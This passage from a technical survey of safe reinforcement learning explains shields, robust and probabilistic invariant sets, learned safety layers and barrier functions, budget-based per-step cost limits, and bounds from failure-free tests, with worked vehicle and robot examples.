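1. Start with a shield that allows only the safest actions.
2. Take a choice from a log, together with the history that led to it, and add it to what the shield allows.
3. Compute the failure probability of the most dangerous policy that the enlarged shield would allow.
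4. Keep the addition if this probability is within the limit. Otherwise, discard it.

The order of the log matters, because an early addition can use up risk that a more useful one would have needed.

The shield can also learn from the agent's own episodes, as long as it updates only between them. Suppose the shield in the coin-toss example could update at every step. The coin sends the agent left, and the policy proposes the fatal action. The shield checks whether it can add this permission, finds a worst-case failure probability of 50%, and allows the action. If the coin had sent the agent right, the same check would have allowed the fatal action there. The agent therefore fails whichever way the coin lands, even though each shield it uses is safe by itself. This happens because the shield adds a permission only for the side where the coin has landed, so it never checks the combined risk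 of allowing the fatal action on both sides.

With updates between episodes, the shield blocks the fatal action the first time. From the next episode on, the shield may allow the action on that side, but then keeps blocking it on the other side.

The experiments covered four simulated environments: a corridor with slippery cells, a device that manages its battery, and two drone delivery tasks. The table shows the results for an agent that ignores safety, under a 20% limit. Each cell after the first column of numbers gives the failure probability and the share of actions the shield allowed, both in percent. The local shield blocks actions that raise the risk by more than a fixed amount.

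| Environment | Risk without shield | Classical | Local | Built from a log | Updated between episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 12.5 | 0 / 2 | 12.5 / 74 | 12.5 / 97 | 12.5 / 94 |
| Battery | 47.9 | 0 / 77 | 47.9 / 100 | 9.7 / 91 | 6.2 / 87 |
| Small drone task | 24.0 | 0 / 21 | 24.0 / 100 | 20.0 / 66 | 16.0 / 54 |
| Large drone task | 91.2 | 0 / 16 | 13.9 / 92 | 20.0 / 74 | 19.7 / 73 |

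The local shield blocked nothing in two of the four environments and broke the limit in both. In the large drone task it stayed within the limit and allowed more actions than the shields with a guarantee, but nobody could have known this in advance. When the agent acted at random in the same task, the failure probability under the local shield was 10.1% when the limit was 5%.

The pessimistic shield was too conservative in these tests, and the optimistic one had no advantage over the local shield. Shields without memory were often much stricter than shields with memory, although they sometimes allowed more in the battery task. Even the slowest shield processed about 700 queries a second. All the guarantees depend on the designer knowing the environment's transition probabilities exactly.

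### When the probabilities are uncertain

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) extends *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which requires known transition probabilities, to models that give only a set of possible values for each probability. The limit must hold for the worst values in the set.

The shield tracks the agent's budget, which is the probability of failure it is still allowed. With each action, the agent must declare a budget for every possible next state. The shield accepts the choice if the expected next budget, under the worst-case transition probabilities, is no larger than the current budget. Each declared budget must be at least an upper bound on the lowest risk achievable from that state, and the budget in a failed state must be 1.

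Under these rules, the expected budget starts at the limit and never rises. A failed state has a budget of 1, so the probability of failure can't exceed the expected budget, and therefore can't exceed the limit.

In the coin-toss example, the agent can declare a budget of 1 on the left and 0 on the right. The average is 0.5, so the shield accepts, and the agent may take the fatal action only on the left. If the coin instead lands left with a probability somewhere between 40% and 60%, the worst-case average is 0.6 and the shield rejects this budget. The agent can then declare 5/6 on the left and 0 on the right, which lets it take the fatal action on the left with probability 5/6.

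Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that their shield is sound and, under some conditions, optimal, meaning that safe policies lose no reward or only a small, bounded amount. The impossibility theorem doesn't rule this out, because the agent now supplies information that an ordinary shield lacks. By declaring its budgets, the agent commits in advance to how it would act on the side of the coin that doesn't come up.

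To find the sets of probabilities, they sample every action in every state of a simulator and compute a confidence interval for each transition. The resulting guarantee has three main assumptions:

- The safety-relevant part of the environment has finitely many states and actions.
- The samples come from the same environment in which the agent will act.
- The designer knows which transitions are possible, or at least a minimum probability for every transition that is. Without this, a transition that never occurred in the samples might still exist.

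The guarantee also involves two separate probabilities. The limit on failures holds only if the sets contain all the true values, which they did with 95% confidence in the experiments. If the sets miss any true value, the error affects every episode, so running more episodes doesn't average it out.

The experiments used two variants each of a media streaming task, a grid world and the game Pacman. The robust shields met the required safety level, but shields built from the best single estimate of each probability often did not when there were few samples. With few samples, the robust shields earned less reward, and in one Pacman variant the sets were at first too wide to construct a shield. Each measured safety rate came from only 15 evaluation episodes, so the case for safety depends mainly on the theorem.

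### Probabilistic invariant sets

The controlled invariant set has a counterpart for random outcomes. A set is an (N, ε)-probabilistic controlled invariant set if, from each of its states, some policy keeps the system inside for N steps with probability at least 1 − ε. The guarantee weakens over longer runs. With N = 10 and ε = 0.01, a run of 1,000 steps contains 100 periods of 10 steps, so the guaranteed probability of staying inside throughout is only 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

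*Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues, 2026) constructs these sets from recorded transitions. The method works backwards, like the recursion for safety with certainty, but computes a cautious estimate of the probability of staying inside the set. It keeps the states where this estimate is at least 1 − ε, then repeats the calculation on the smaller set until the set stops changing.

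A set found this way may look safe only because of chance patterns in the data, since the search selects whatever looks best on those data. Hashimoto and colleagues therefore certify the finished set with fresh, independent data. Each later update also needs fresh data or an additional statistical argument. They describe repeated updating without either as a practical procedure that the theory motivates but doesn't certify.

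The method also assumes that the transition probabilities depend linearly on known features of the state and action, that the number of actions is finite, and that the designer can supply an initial safe set. When N is greater than 1, an action on the safe list is safe only if suitable actions follow it, so a policy that picks freely from the list at each step may lose the N-step guarantee.

One experiment tested the shield on a simulated car that has to build up momentum to climb out of a valley. Two learning algorithms each completed 30 training runs with the shield and 30 without it. For both algorithms, 9 runs had no unsafe step without the shield, and all 30 had none with it. With the shield, one algorithm reached the goal in 28 runs instead of 23, and the other in 20 instead of 23. The car's motion is deterministic, so the results don't show how well the method handles random outcomes.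 The experiment also used a tuned parameter in place of the theoretical confidence level.

### What failure-free tests show

Thirty runs without a failure are encouraging, but they are compatible with a fairly high failure rate. If each episode fails independently with probability p, the probability of n episodes without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this equals 5%:

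p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

| Episodes without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure probability |
|---|---|
| 15 | 18% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If the true failure rate were 1%, a tester would see 300 clean episodes only about 5% of the time, so 300 clean episodes give a one-sided 95% upper bound of about 1% on the failure rate. The two-sided Clopper–Pearson interval, which Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use for their transition probabilities, gives an upper bound of 1.2%. A single failure among the 300 episodes raises the one-sided bound to about 1.6%.

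The bound applies per episode, so a system that passes 300 tests could still have a 63% chance of failing at least once in its next 100 episodes. Stricter limits also require many more tests. Supporting a limit of one failure in a million episodes takes about 3 million episodes without a failure.

The calculation also assumes that the episodes are independent and that the system doesn't change. Counting 1,000 steps of one drive as 1,000 tests is wrong, because the steps share the same road, weather and sensor calibration. If the policy keeps learning after the test, the bound applies only to the version that was tested. A tester who fixes a fault and starts again can count only the episodes after the fix, and should decide in advance how many to run. Otherwise, repeated attempts will eventually produce a series without failures by luck.

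The bound applies only to the conditions tested. A filter designed for dry brakes can pass 300 episodes on dry roads and still let the vehicle hit the wall when it rains.

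## What can be guaranteed when the constraint or the model is learned

A filter designed for braking on dry roads fails in the rain because its designer supplied the wrong model. A system that learned its model from experience could detect that the road is wet. But some dangers are revealed only by accidents, and the filter is supposed to prevent even the first accident.

### Two unlabelled pedals

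Suppose the vehicle is rolling towards the wall and has two unlabelled pedals, a brake and an accelerator. The vehicle will crash unless the learner presses the brake now. The brake is on the left in world A and on the right in world B. Before the first press, the learner has made the same observations in both worlds, so it presses the left pedal with the same probability q in both. The vehicle therefore crashes with probability 1 − q in world A and q in world B. Whatever the algorithm, the probability of a crash is at least 50% in one of the two worlds.

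*Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) describes the Heaven or Hell problem, where one action has unlimited positive reward, the other has unlimited negative reward, and the agent can only guess which is which. Penalties don't prevent the first mistake. An agent that explores at random has to visit an undesirable state before it can label that state undesirable, as *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2014) points out.

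Much of the theory of reinforcement learning avoids the problem by assuming that every state can be reached from every other, so that no mistake is permanent. This assumption fails for a vehicle that can be wrecked, because a wrecked vehicle can't return to the start and try a different action. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) proves negative results for learners without the assumption, and warns that algorithms that rely on it may fail catastrophically in real environments.

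### A safe start and a way to extend it

If the learner also knows that the handbrake stops the vehicle, it doesn't have to press either pedal. A known safe action removes the immediate danger, but a learner that only uses the handbrake never finds out what the pedals do. To try other actions safely, it needs some regularity that lets it infer something about untried actions from those it has tried.

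At 45 m and 20 m/s, full braking (−5 m/s²) leads to a state with 5 m to spare. Suppose the learner knows this and knows that each additional 1 m/s² of acceleration uses up at most 2.3 m of that margin. Every action up to −5 + 5/2.3 = −2.83 m/s² is then known to be safe. The next time the vehicle is in this state, the learner tries −2.83 and measures 0.81 m to spare. This extends the known safe range to −2.48, and the next trial extends it to −2.43. The trials approach the true limit of −2.42 without crossing it.

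The result depends on the figure of 2.3. If the learner believed that 1 m/s² uses up at most 1 m, it would consider coasting safe before its first trial, and coasting would leave the vehicle 5 m short of its stopping distance. The result also depends on the room at the start. According to *Learning When Not to Learn*, methods that learn constraints using a safe fallback action generally assume that the violation at each step is bounded and that the baseline satisfies the constraint with a known amount of slack. With no slack, the learner in the example could try only full braking.

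A learner may also be unable to reach some safe policies without trying an unsafe one. Suppose a drone has a known safe route to the left of a tree, and a shorter route to the right is also safe. If the drone can only change its route gradually, every sequence of changes from left to right includes a route through the tree, so it never tries the shorter route.

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) gets its safe start from a conservative policy derived from a small amount of recorded data or from a simulator. The agent plans in a learned model and falls back on this policy when needed. Planned runs end as soon as the conservative policy takes over, which encourages the agent to find rewarding behaviour that doesn't depend on that policy.

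Another option is for the agent to get help from a mentor. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, a mentor explores by choosing actions for the agent. The agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it defers to the mentor falls to zero. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) also uses a mentor and assumes no prior knowledge of the environment. The mentor's prior knowledge takes the place of the agent's, so the agent is only as safe as the mentor while it is learning.

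### A learned linear safety layer

An influential early design came from Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*. They wanted to keep measurable quantities, such as the temperature in a data centre, below fixed limits. For each such signal c, a neural network learns from recorded transitions how strongly the action affects the next value:

c(s′) ≈ c(s) + g(s)·a

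The network's output g(s) depends on the state in any way the data suggest, but the prediction is linear in the action. This makes it easy to find the closest action that keeps every signal cᵢ at or below its limit Cᵢ. For each constraint, the layer computes

λᵢ = max{0, (gᵢ·a_proposed + cᵢ − Cᵢ) / (gᵢ·gᵢ)}

and then subtracts λⱼgⱼ from the proposal, where j is the constraint with the largest λ. Suppose the temperature is 24 °C, the limit is 25 °C, and each unit of extra computing load adds 0.5 °C. If the policy proposes 4 units, the predicted temperature is 26 °C. The formula gives λ = 1/0.25 = 4 and a corrected action of 4 − 4 × 0.5 = 2 units, which leads to exactly 25 °C.

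The proof assumes that an admissible action exists and that at most one constraint is active (limits the corrected action). Suppose a drone in a corner may not move closer to the north or east wall, and the policy proposes 1 m/s north and 0.8 m/s east. The formula removes only the northward motion, so the drone hits the east wall. Dalal and colleagues suggest merging such constraints into one, for example a constraint on the distance to the nearest wall. The optimisation problem also leaves out actuator limits, so the formula can return a braking command stronger than the brakes can deliver.

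A less obvious weakness of the linear model is that it predicts no change in the signal when a = 0, but a vehicle that coasts at 20 m/s gets 10 m closer to the wall every half second. Suppose the signal is minus the gap and the training data contain random accelerations between −5 and 3 m/s². The true change at this speed is 10 + 0.125a, but the best fit of the form g·a has g ≈ −1.45, which has the wrong sign. The model therefore predicts that full throttle increases the gap, and the layer would respond to danger by accelerating. Adding a second learned term for the change when a = 0 fixes this. Omitting that term did less damage in the original experiments, probably because the actions were either velocities or forces spread evenly around zero.

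Even a perfect one-step prediction doesn't ensure that an admissible action exists later. If the layer uses the gap as its signal, it requires the next gap to be above zero. Under that rule, the vehicle starting at 30 m and 20 m/s ran out of admissible actions after 1.5 seconds. Dalal and colleagues dealt with inertia by starting the correction early. In their spaceship tasks, the layer acted when the ship was within 0.05 units of the walls of a corridor 1 unit wide.

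Dalal and colleagues tested the layer on four simulated tasks, two with a ball and two with a spaceship, using ten random seeds for each. With the layer, no run violated a constraint during policy training. Penalties in the reward led to many violations at every setting they tried, and in the spaceship tasks only the agent with the layer learned to reach the target. The count excludes the data used to train the layer, which came from 1,000 episodes of random actions per task, each ending at a time limit or a violation. In a real plant, they explain, a conservative backup controller would take over at a cautious threshold, so their method also depends on an existing safe fallback.

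Later work has criticised the design more than it has retested it. In *POLICEd RL*, Bouvier, Nagpal and Mehr (2024) object that a layer that only corrects actions needs a precise model of the robot, which is rarely available in reinforcement learning. They also note that only experiments support the wider margin for inertia. The zero violations therefore show that the margins were wide enough for those four tasks, but not how wide a margin another system needs.

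### Guarantees that hold with high probability

To get a guarantee, the learner has to track how wrong its estimates could be. Suppose the limit on a cost is 0.4 and the learner estimates 0.3 for an action, with an uncertainty of 0.15. The cost could be as high as 0.45, so the learner avoids the action. Once other data have reduced the uncertainty to 0.05, the upper bound is 0.35 and the learner can take the action.

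Shi, Liang and Shroff (2023), in *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints*, combine such upper bounds with the backward recursion. An action is allowed if, for every possible next state, the upper bound on the action's cost is within the limit and that state is in the estimated safe set for the next step. They prove that with probability 1 − p, the constraint holds at every step of every episode, so p is the failure probability for the whole of training, not for each step or episode.

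This strong result needs strong assumptions:

- The costs and transition probabilities are linear functions of known features, so only their coefficients have to be learned.
- The learner knows a safe policy to start from, including its cost at each step. Without one, Shi and colleagues note, nothing could rule out unsafe states in the first episode.
- The learner knows which states can follow each action, though not how likely they are. If it overlooked an unsafe one, it could walk into it. If it wrongly expected an unsafe one, it might avoid the best action forever.

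Two further assumptions, on the shape of the feature set and the smoothness of rewards and transitions, limit the learner's *regret*, the total reward it loses compared with the best safe policy. Over K episodes, regret grows at most in proportion to √K/Δ, apart from logarithmic factors, where Δ is roughly the gap between the known policy's costs and the limit. Quadrupling the number of episodes therefore roughly halves the bound on the average loss per episode. Shi and colleagues also prove that no safe algorithm can avoid a loss that grows with 1/Δ², which is large when the known policy's costs are very close to the limit.

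Features in which everything is linear are rarely available for robots. Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, instead assume that the dynamics are smooth and model them with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts an average and a spread that widens away from the data. Their shield applies model predictive shielding to this learned model, but surrounds each predicted state with an uncertainty region and requires the whole region to be safe. The designer has to supply the backup policy and its invariant set.

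If each accepted action carries a risk of at most εₜ that the backup fails, the total risk over a run is at most the sum of the εₜ. This bound holds when the model is *calibrated*, meaning that its errors stay within its stated uncertainty, which happens with probability 1 − δ. The bound also relies on treating the predicted states as normally distributed.

The stated size of the uncertainty regions is questionable. The formula takes it from a one-dimensional normal distribution. In a task with 11 state variables and a tolerance of 0.01%, a region of that size contains only about 76% of the distribution. The shield compares the regions with flat boundaries, so each check of one boundary at one predicted step does carry a risk of at most 0.01%. But the simulated recovery in that task has 100 steps, so the risks could add up to 1% for each boundary. A designer using the method should divide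 the tolerance by the number of checks.

The shielded agent was safe at the end of training in all five runs of each of the ten simulated tasks. In one obstacle course, an agent that only limited its average cost got more reward (34.2 against 22.9) but was never safe. Goodall and Belardinelli acknowledge that the shield let violations through early in training, before the model was well calibrated. A theorem that assumes calibration does not cover that period, which is when a real robot would need the protection most.

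*Sampling* is an alternative to uncertainty regions. Suppose the data are compatible with brakes that deliver 4, 5 or 6 m/s². A filter that uses the average allows 40 m to stop from 20 m/s, and the vehicle crashes if the true value is 4. A filter that must be safe for all three values allows 50 m. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) draws many possible models of the dynamics and accepts a policy only if it meets a slightly tightened limit under every one of them. If enough models are drawn, at least one is probably very close to the truth, and a policy that is safe for that model is safe in reality.

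Vignola and colleagues assume that the real dynamics differ from a prior model by a known, bounded amount, and that at least one policy meets the cost limit with some slack for all dynamics within that bound. The second assumption ensures that the set of acceptable policies is never empty. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, the expected total cost stays within the limit in every episode. This doesn't guarantee that any particular step is safe, and they name per-step safety as future work.

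The theorem can require an enormous number of sampled models. Suppose a problem has four state variables, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, episodes of 100 steps, a cost of up to 1 per step and a slack of 0.5. The theorem requires a sampled model that matches the real dynamics to within 0.0000025 everywhere, and the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Vignola and colleagues report that far fewer samples were enough in practice, but the guarantee doesn't cover runs with fewer samples than the theorem requires.

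The experiments support requiring safety under every sampled model. On two simulated swing-up tasks, a pendulum and a pole on a cart, the method stayed within its limit throughout training in five runs, while a version that used only the average model violated the limit in both tasks. The method was also tested on a real miniature race car that updated its controls 60 times a second, with training starting from recorded drives and an ensemble of neural networks replacing the Gaussian process. The car improved on its starting policy and stayed safe in three runs, while the version that used the average had higher collision costs during training.

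### Learned barrier functions

A neural network can also learn the barrier function itself. Yang and Sibai (2025) train such a network in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* by penalising three kinds of error: a negative value at a state labelled safe, a positive value at a state labelled unsafe, and a value that falls too quickly during a safe transition. They note that learned barriers scale better than computed ones but are not guaranteed to be correct.

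Someone also has to supply the labels, which Yang and Sibai get from expert demonstrations. They assume that an expert who departs from a known controller is probably avoiding something. This is useful for hazards such as tailgating that are hard to put into a formula. If the expert departs for another reason, the network learns to treat a safe region as dangerous, which reduces performance but not safety. In four simulated tasks, the resulting filters did about as well as ones trained with the correct labels.

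A low training error doesn't make a barrier valid. Suppose a network reproduces d − v²/10 exactly for speeds from 0 to 30 m/s, except between 19.9 and 20.1 m/s, where its output is 10 m too high. The average error is under 7 cm. At 20 m/s, the filter lets the vehicle coast from a gap of 41 m to 31 m. No admissible action remains there, and even with full braking the vehicle hits the wall at 9.5 m/s. If the gaps in the test range up to 200 m, the states wrongly classified as safe make up about 0.03% of the total, and a test of 1,000 random states has a 72% chance of including none of them. Similarly, Dalal and colleagues found that when they collected data with one fixed action per episode, the predictions became more accurate but the safety layer performed worse.

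The barrier therefore needs a separate proof that covers all states, including those between the samples. One approach uses an SMT solver, a program that searches for a counterexample to a logical formula, but such solvers scale poorly to large networks. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) instead encloses the nonlinear parts of the problem between linear functions. For example, a common network unit outputs its input x if x is positive and zero otherwise. For x between −1 and 1, its output lies between 0 and (x + 1)/2. Passing such bounds through the whole network gives a lower limit on the barrier condition for an entire region of states. If that limit is non-negative, the whole region is verified. A negative limit may only mean that the bounds are too loose. The method outperformed existing SMT-based tools in the paper's benchmarks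 and handled much larger networks.

Designers can also build the network to be easy to check. Bouvier and colleagues force their policy to be affine (linear plus a constant) in a buffer region next to the unsafe set. An affine function takes its largest and smallest values at the corners of the region, so checking the corners covers the whole region. The robot's dynamics are not affine, so they add an allowance for the nonlinearity, which has to be estimated. They consider only constraints of relative degree one.

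A verified invariant set can be too small to be useful. For a simulated hopping robot with 11 state variables, Goodall and Belardinelli computed and verified an invariant set around a balanced posture. The robot never fell, but the shield intervened at every step, so the learned policy never controlled the robot. It received the full bonus for staying upright and nothing for hopping forward. They conclude that verifying large enough sets for such systems remains an open problem.

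Any such proof also holds only for the dynamics used in the verification. If those dynamics were learned too, the designer needs a bound on their error, and the barrier condition has to hold with enough margin to cover that error.

### A filter limits the data that could correct it

A filter controls which actions the agent tries, and therefore which of the filter's errors can be discovered. If it admits an unsafe action, an accident will eventually reveal the mistake, but the agent never tries the actions the filter rejects, so the filter never gets the data that would show a wrongly rejected action to be safe.

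*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes an action whose risk is between 10% and 30%, while the limit is 20%. A cautious shield uses the upper bound of 30% and blocks the action. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, gives a 95% confidence interval of that width after 184 trials. If the true risk is 15%, showing that it is below 20% would take roughly 740 trials, but the cautious shield stops the agent at 184. An optimistic shield uses the lower bound of 10% and lets the trials continue, which exceeds the limit if the true risk is 30%.

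Bouvier and colleagues observe that a network learning its safety certificate from violations gets fewer examples as the policy approaches zero violations. The certificate may then be least reliable for the policy that looks safest.

A better solution is to explore the admissible set more thoroughly. Shi and colleagues add a bonus for transitions whose safety is uncertain, including those later in the episode, because uncertainty about safety at step 10 can keep the learner from taking the best action at step 1. Vignola and colleagues require each new policy to visit states where the model is uncertain enough, and training ends when no acceptable policy can do so. With either method, the learner still needs a simulator, a mentor or someone else's data to learn about actions unlike anything in the admissible set.

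### How these failures show

The most direct test of a learned model is to count how often the measured next state falls outside the model's predicted interval. With 95% intervals, this should happen on about 5% of steps. An overall rate near 5% can hide a much higher rate in new states. Suppose the test contains 9,000 steps in familiar states with 450 misses, and 100 steps in new states with 40 misses. The overall miss rate is 5.4%, but the rate in new states is 40%. The tester should therefore group the steps by distance from the nearest training data and compute the miss rate for each group.

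Violations that cluster at the edge of the data suggest that the model extrapolates badly. Suppose the vehicle learns its stopping distance from drives at 5 to 15 m/s by fitting a straight line, which gives about 2v − 9.2 metres at speed v. Within that range the line is never more than 1.7 m too low, so a margin of 2 m seems enough. At 20 m/s the line is 9 m too low, and at 25 m/s it is 22 m too low. A policy rewarded for speed will soon exceed the recorded speeds, and its crashes will begin just above 15 m/s. The remedy is to forbid speeds outside the data until gradual, deliberate tests have extended the range. If the violations occur among states that the data covers well, more data probably won't help, and the designer should look for a missing variable, a delay or an error in the constraint.

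## Setting per-step limits from a remaining budget and under changing conditions

Most of the limits so far were constant throughout an episode. But when harm accumulates, the limit on the next action has to depend on what has already happened. For example, an inspection robot in a nuclear plant absorbs radiation that slowly damages its electronics. Suppose it can tolerate 10 units of radiation over a mission of 100 steps. The filter has to turn this total, called the safety budget, into a limit τ on the dose from the next action.

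### From a total to a limit per step

Let Bₜ be the budget that remains before step t, and cₜ the cost that the executed action actually incurs, so that Bₜ₊₁ = Bₜ − cₜ. If the realized cost never exceeds the limit (cₜ ≤ τₜ) and the limit never exceeds the remaining budget (τₜ ≤ Bₜ), then

Bₜ₊₁ = Bₜ − cₜ ≥ Bₜ − τₜ ≥ 0.

The remaining budget Bₜ never becomes negative, so the total cost never exceeds the original budget. The proof works for any policy and any rule that sets the per-step limit τₜ between zero and Bₜ.

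The simplest rule divides the remaining budget equally among the remaining steps. With T steps in total, τₜ = Bₜ/(T − t), so the robot starts with a limit of 10/100 = 0.1. CPSS, the filter in Tomashevskiy's *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026), starts from this rule and tightens the limit further in dense or rapidly changing traffic. The paper's theorem requires the limits to add up to no more than the budget, but the equal-share rule often breaks this condition. If the robot uses none of its budget, its limit rises from 0.1 to 10 by the last step, and the 100 limits add up to about 52. The robot still can't exceed its budget, because no single limit exceeds what is left.

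After 99 steps without radiation, the rising limit allows the whole 10-unit dose in one step. If 10 units at once do more damage than 100 doses of 0.1, the designer also needs a fixed cap on single doses.

### When budget remains but no action is admissible

The proof assumes that the filter always finds an action within the limit. Suppose the robot starts in a room where the lowest possible dose per step is 0.5. The equal-share limit is 0.1, so no action is admissible, although the whole budget remains. If the robot could leave the room in ten steps at that dose and met no radiation afterwards, it would use only half the budget. The rule would not allow a dose of 0.5 until 20 steps were left.

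A looser rule sets τₜ = Bₜ, which lets the robot leave the room. It also lets the policy spend all 10 units on a shortcut in the first few steps. After that, only zero-cost actions are admissible, and there may be none in a contaminated corridor.

Neither rule accounts for what the rest of the mission will cost. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*, compute the smallest budget with which an action is safe. They count damage in whole units, at most one per step, in a system with finitely many states. The minimal budget satisfies

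k(s, a) = max over possible s′ of [damage on the way to s′ + min over a′ of k(s′, a′)].

The maximum covers the worst outcome, and the minimum assumes the best choice of later actions. An action is admissible if k(s, a) does not exceed the remaining budget.

Suppose the robot has three steps left and can pass only one more hot spot without exceeding its budget. The left corridor has a hot spot at its entrance and is clear afterwards. The right corridor starts clear but has two hot spots further on, and the robot can't turn round. The minimal budget is 1 on the left and 2 on the right, so only the left corridor is admissible. The equal-share limit is 1/3 per step, which rules out the left corridor because of the hot spot at its entrance and allows the right one, where the robot exceeds its budget.

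The minimal budget also provides recursive feasibility. If k(s, a) ≤ B, then in every possible next state, the damage from the action plus the smallest budget needed to continue is at most B, so the remaining budget covers at least one action there. To compute k, Castellano and colleagues set it to zero everywhere and apply the formula repeatedly until the values stop changing. Starting from zero avoids solutions that are stricter than necessary, which result from adding the same positive constant to every value. The formula depends on which transitions are possible, but not on how likely they are.

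In *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, McMahan and Zhu (2023) allow costs of any size, including negative ones, but require the total to stay within the budget at every moment. For example, a car regains some of its budget when it refuels, but it can't drive on fuel it will buy later. Their planner considers an action only if its worst possible cost fits into the remaining budget. They point out that, unless a zero-cost action is always available, this check alone can lead to a state where no action fits, so the planner also has to look ahead.

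Looking ahead can take a lot of computation. Finding the best policy is NP-hard (no known algorithm solves every large case efficiently) because choosing which actions to spend a limited budget on includes the knapsack problem. With two budgets, such as radiation and battery charge, even finding a policy that stays within both is NP-hard. McMahan and Zhu give efficient algorithms for cases where the amounts that actions use up have few digits, and for cases where designers accept a small overrun.

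### Predicted and realized cost

The proof is about the realized cost, but the filter has to accept or reject an action before the robot absorbs the dose, so it compares the limit with a predicted cost. Suppose an action has a 0.5% chance of releasing 20 units of radiation and otherwise releases none. Its expected cost is 0.1, so it passes the equal-share check at every step until a release occurs. Over 100 steps, the robot has a 39% chance of absorbing 20 units, twice its budget. To enforce the budget, the filter has to compare the limit with an upper bound on the cost, which is 20 here.

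CPSS estimates cost with a proxy, mainly proximity to other vehicles, and its guarantee depends on the accuracy of that estimate. In four simulated driving tasks, it reduced the average collision rate from 8.2% to 0.7%. However, the detailed results tables probably contain errors. In the merging task, the unshielded agent has identical standard deviations for collision rate, proximity risk and minimum distance, which is unlikely for such different quantities. Under one set of conditions, its collision rate and minimum distance also have the same digits, 0.1992 and 19.92.

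### Adding the remaining budget to the state

The policy may also need to know how much budget is left. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration*, give the example of two safe routes that cross inside a hazardous area. A robot that switches routes at the crossing can exceed its budget. A policy that observes only the robot's position can't tell which route the robot took to the crossing.

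An earlier paper solves this by adding the remaining budget to the state. In the method of Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, a variable z starts at the total budget and changes after each step to

z′ = (z − c)/γ,

where γ is the discount factor for safety costs. While z is non-negative, the agent pays the ordinary cost of its task. Once z falls below zero, it pays an infinite cost. If an optimal policy for this problem has a finite expected cost, that policy stays within the budget with probability one, because any positive chance of overspending would make the expectation infinite.

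Training needs a finite penalty, which weakens the guarantee. Suppose exceeding the budget adds a total penalty of 200, and a shortcut saves 0.5 but has a 0.1% chance of exceeding the budget. The expected penalty is 0.2, so the optimal policy takes the shortcut. A larger penalty brings the optimal value closer to its value under an infinite penalty, but in a double-pendulum test, penalties of 10,000 and more produced additional outliers, which Sootla and colleagues attribute to numerical problems.

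With Sauté RL, every test episode stayed within the budget in a pendulum task, but a few exceeded it in the more complex Safety Gym simulations. Sauté RL also doesn't prevent violations during training. The follow-up method, Simmer, starts training with a strict budget and gradually raises it, which can reduce these violations but doesn't rule them out.

*Beyond Hard Constraints* (Brahmanage and Kumar, 2026) combines the added budget with a check on future costs. The method learns two quantities from recorded data: Q(s, a), the lowest expected future cost after action a, and V(s), the lowest from state s. The policy may choose only actions whose Q is within the remaining budget B. If V(s) ≤ B, at least one such action exists. In a deterministic system, V(s) ≤ B continues to hold as each cost is subtracted from the budget, so the total cost stays within the limit.

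A limit that compares an action's expected total cost (its Q-value) with the remaining budget can fail when outcomes are random. Suppose an action has no immediate cost but leads, with equal probability, to a state from which the rest of the mission has a cost of 0 or one from which it has a cost of 10. The action's Q-value is 5, so a robot with a remaining budget of 5 may take it. If the robot lands in the worse state, it still has a budget of 5 but needs 10 to finish the mission.

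Brahmanage and Kumar therefore replace exact subtraction with *soft budget tracking*:

B′ = V(s′) + (B − Q(s, a))/γ.

In the example, the new budget is 10 in the expensive state and 0 in the free one. The average is still 5 and an admissible action exists in both states, but half of the missions cost 10. The theorem accordingly limits only the expected cost. (The shield with declared budgets splits a limit on failure probability between outcomes in a similar way.)

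On 38 benchmark tasks, the average cost was between 57% and 81% of the limit in each of the three task groups. In one task, the mean was 79% of the limit and the standard deviation 210%, so some results must have been above the limit. The methods guarantee different things:

| Method | Guarantee | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Per-step limit from the remaining budget | Every episode stays within budget, even during training | An upper bound on each cost before acting; an admissible action at every step |
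| Minimal budget | The same, and an admissible action always exists | Finitely many states; known possible transitions; a sufficient budget at the start |
| Sauté RL | With probability one, an episode stays within budget | An optimal policy for the infinite penalty |
| Soft budget tracking | The expected total stays within budget | Exact values of the lowest expected future cost; a sufficient budget at the start |

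### LILAC+

A budget limit is one of three constraints in LILAC+, Tomashevskiy's filter for changing driving conditions. The filter describes these conditions by a *context*, which consists of traffic density, the aggressiveness of other drivers and sensor noise. A detector estimates the current context, and a predictor forecasts the next ones from how often each context has followed another. The three constraints are:

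- The context constraint sets thresholds for the gap ahead, the time to collision, the merging gap and the closing speed. Denser predicted traffic makes them stricter.
- The adaptation-speed constraint compares how fast the context will change with how fast the agent can adapt. If the ratio ρ of these speeds is above 1, the filter tightens its thresholds.
- The budget constraint limits the cost of an action to τ = B/N × 1/(1 + αR + β max(0, ρ − 1)), where N is the number of remaining steps, R the predicted risk, and α and β are weights.

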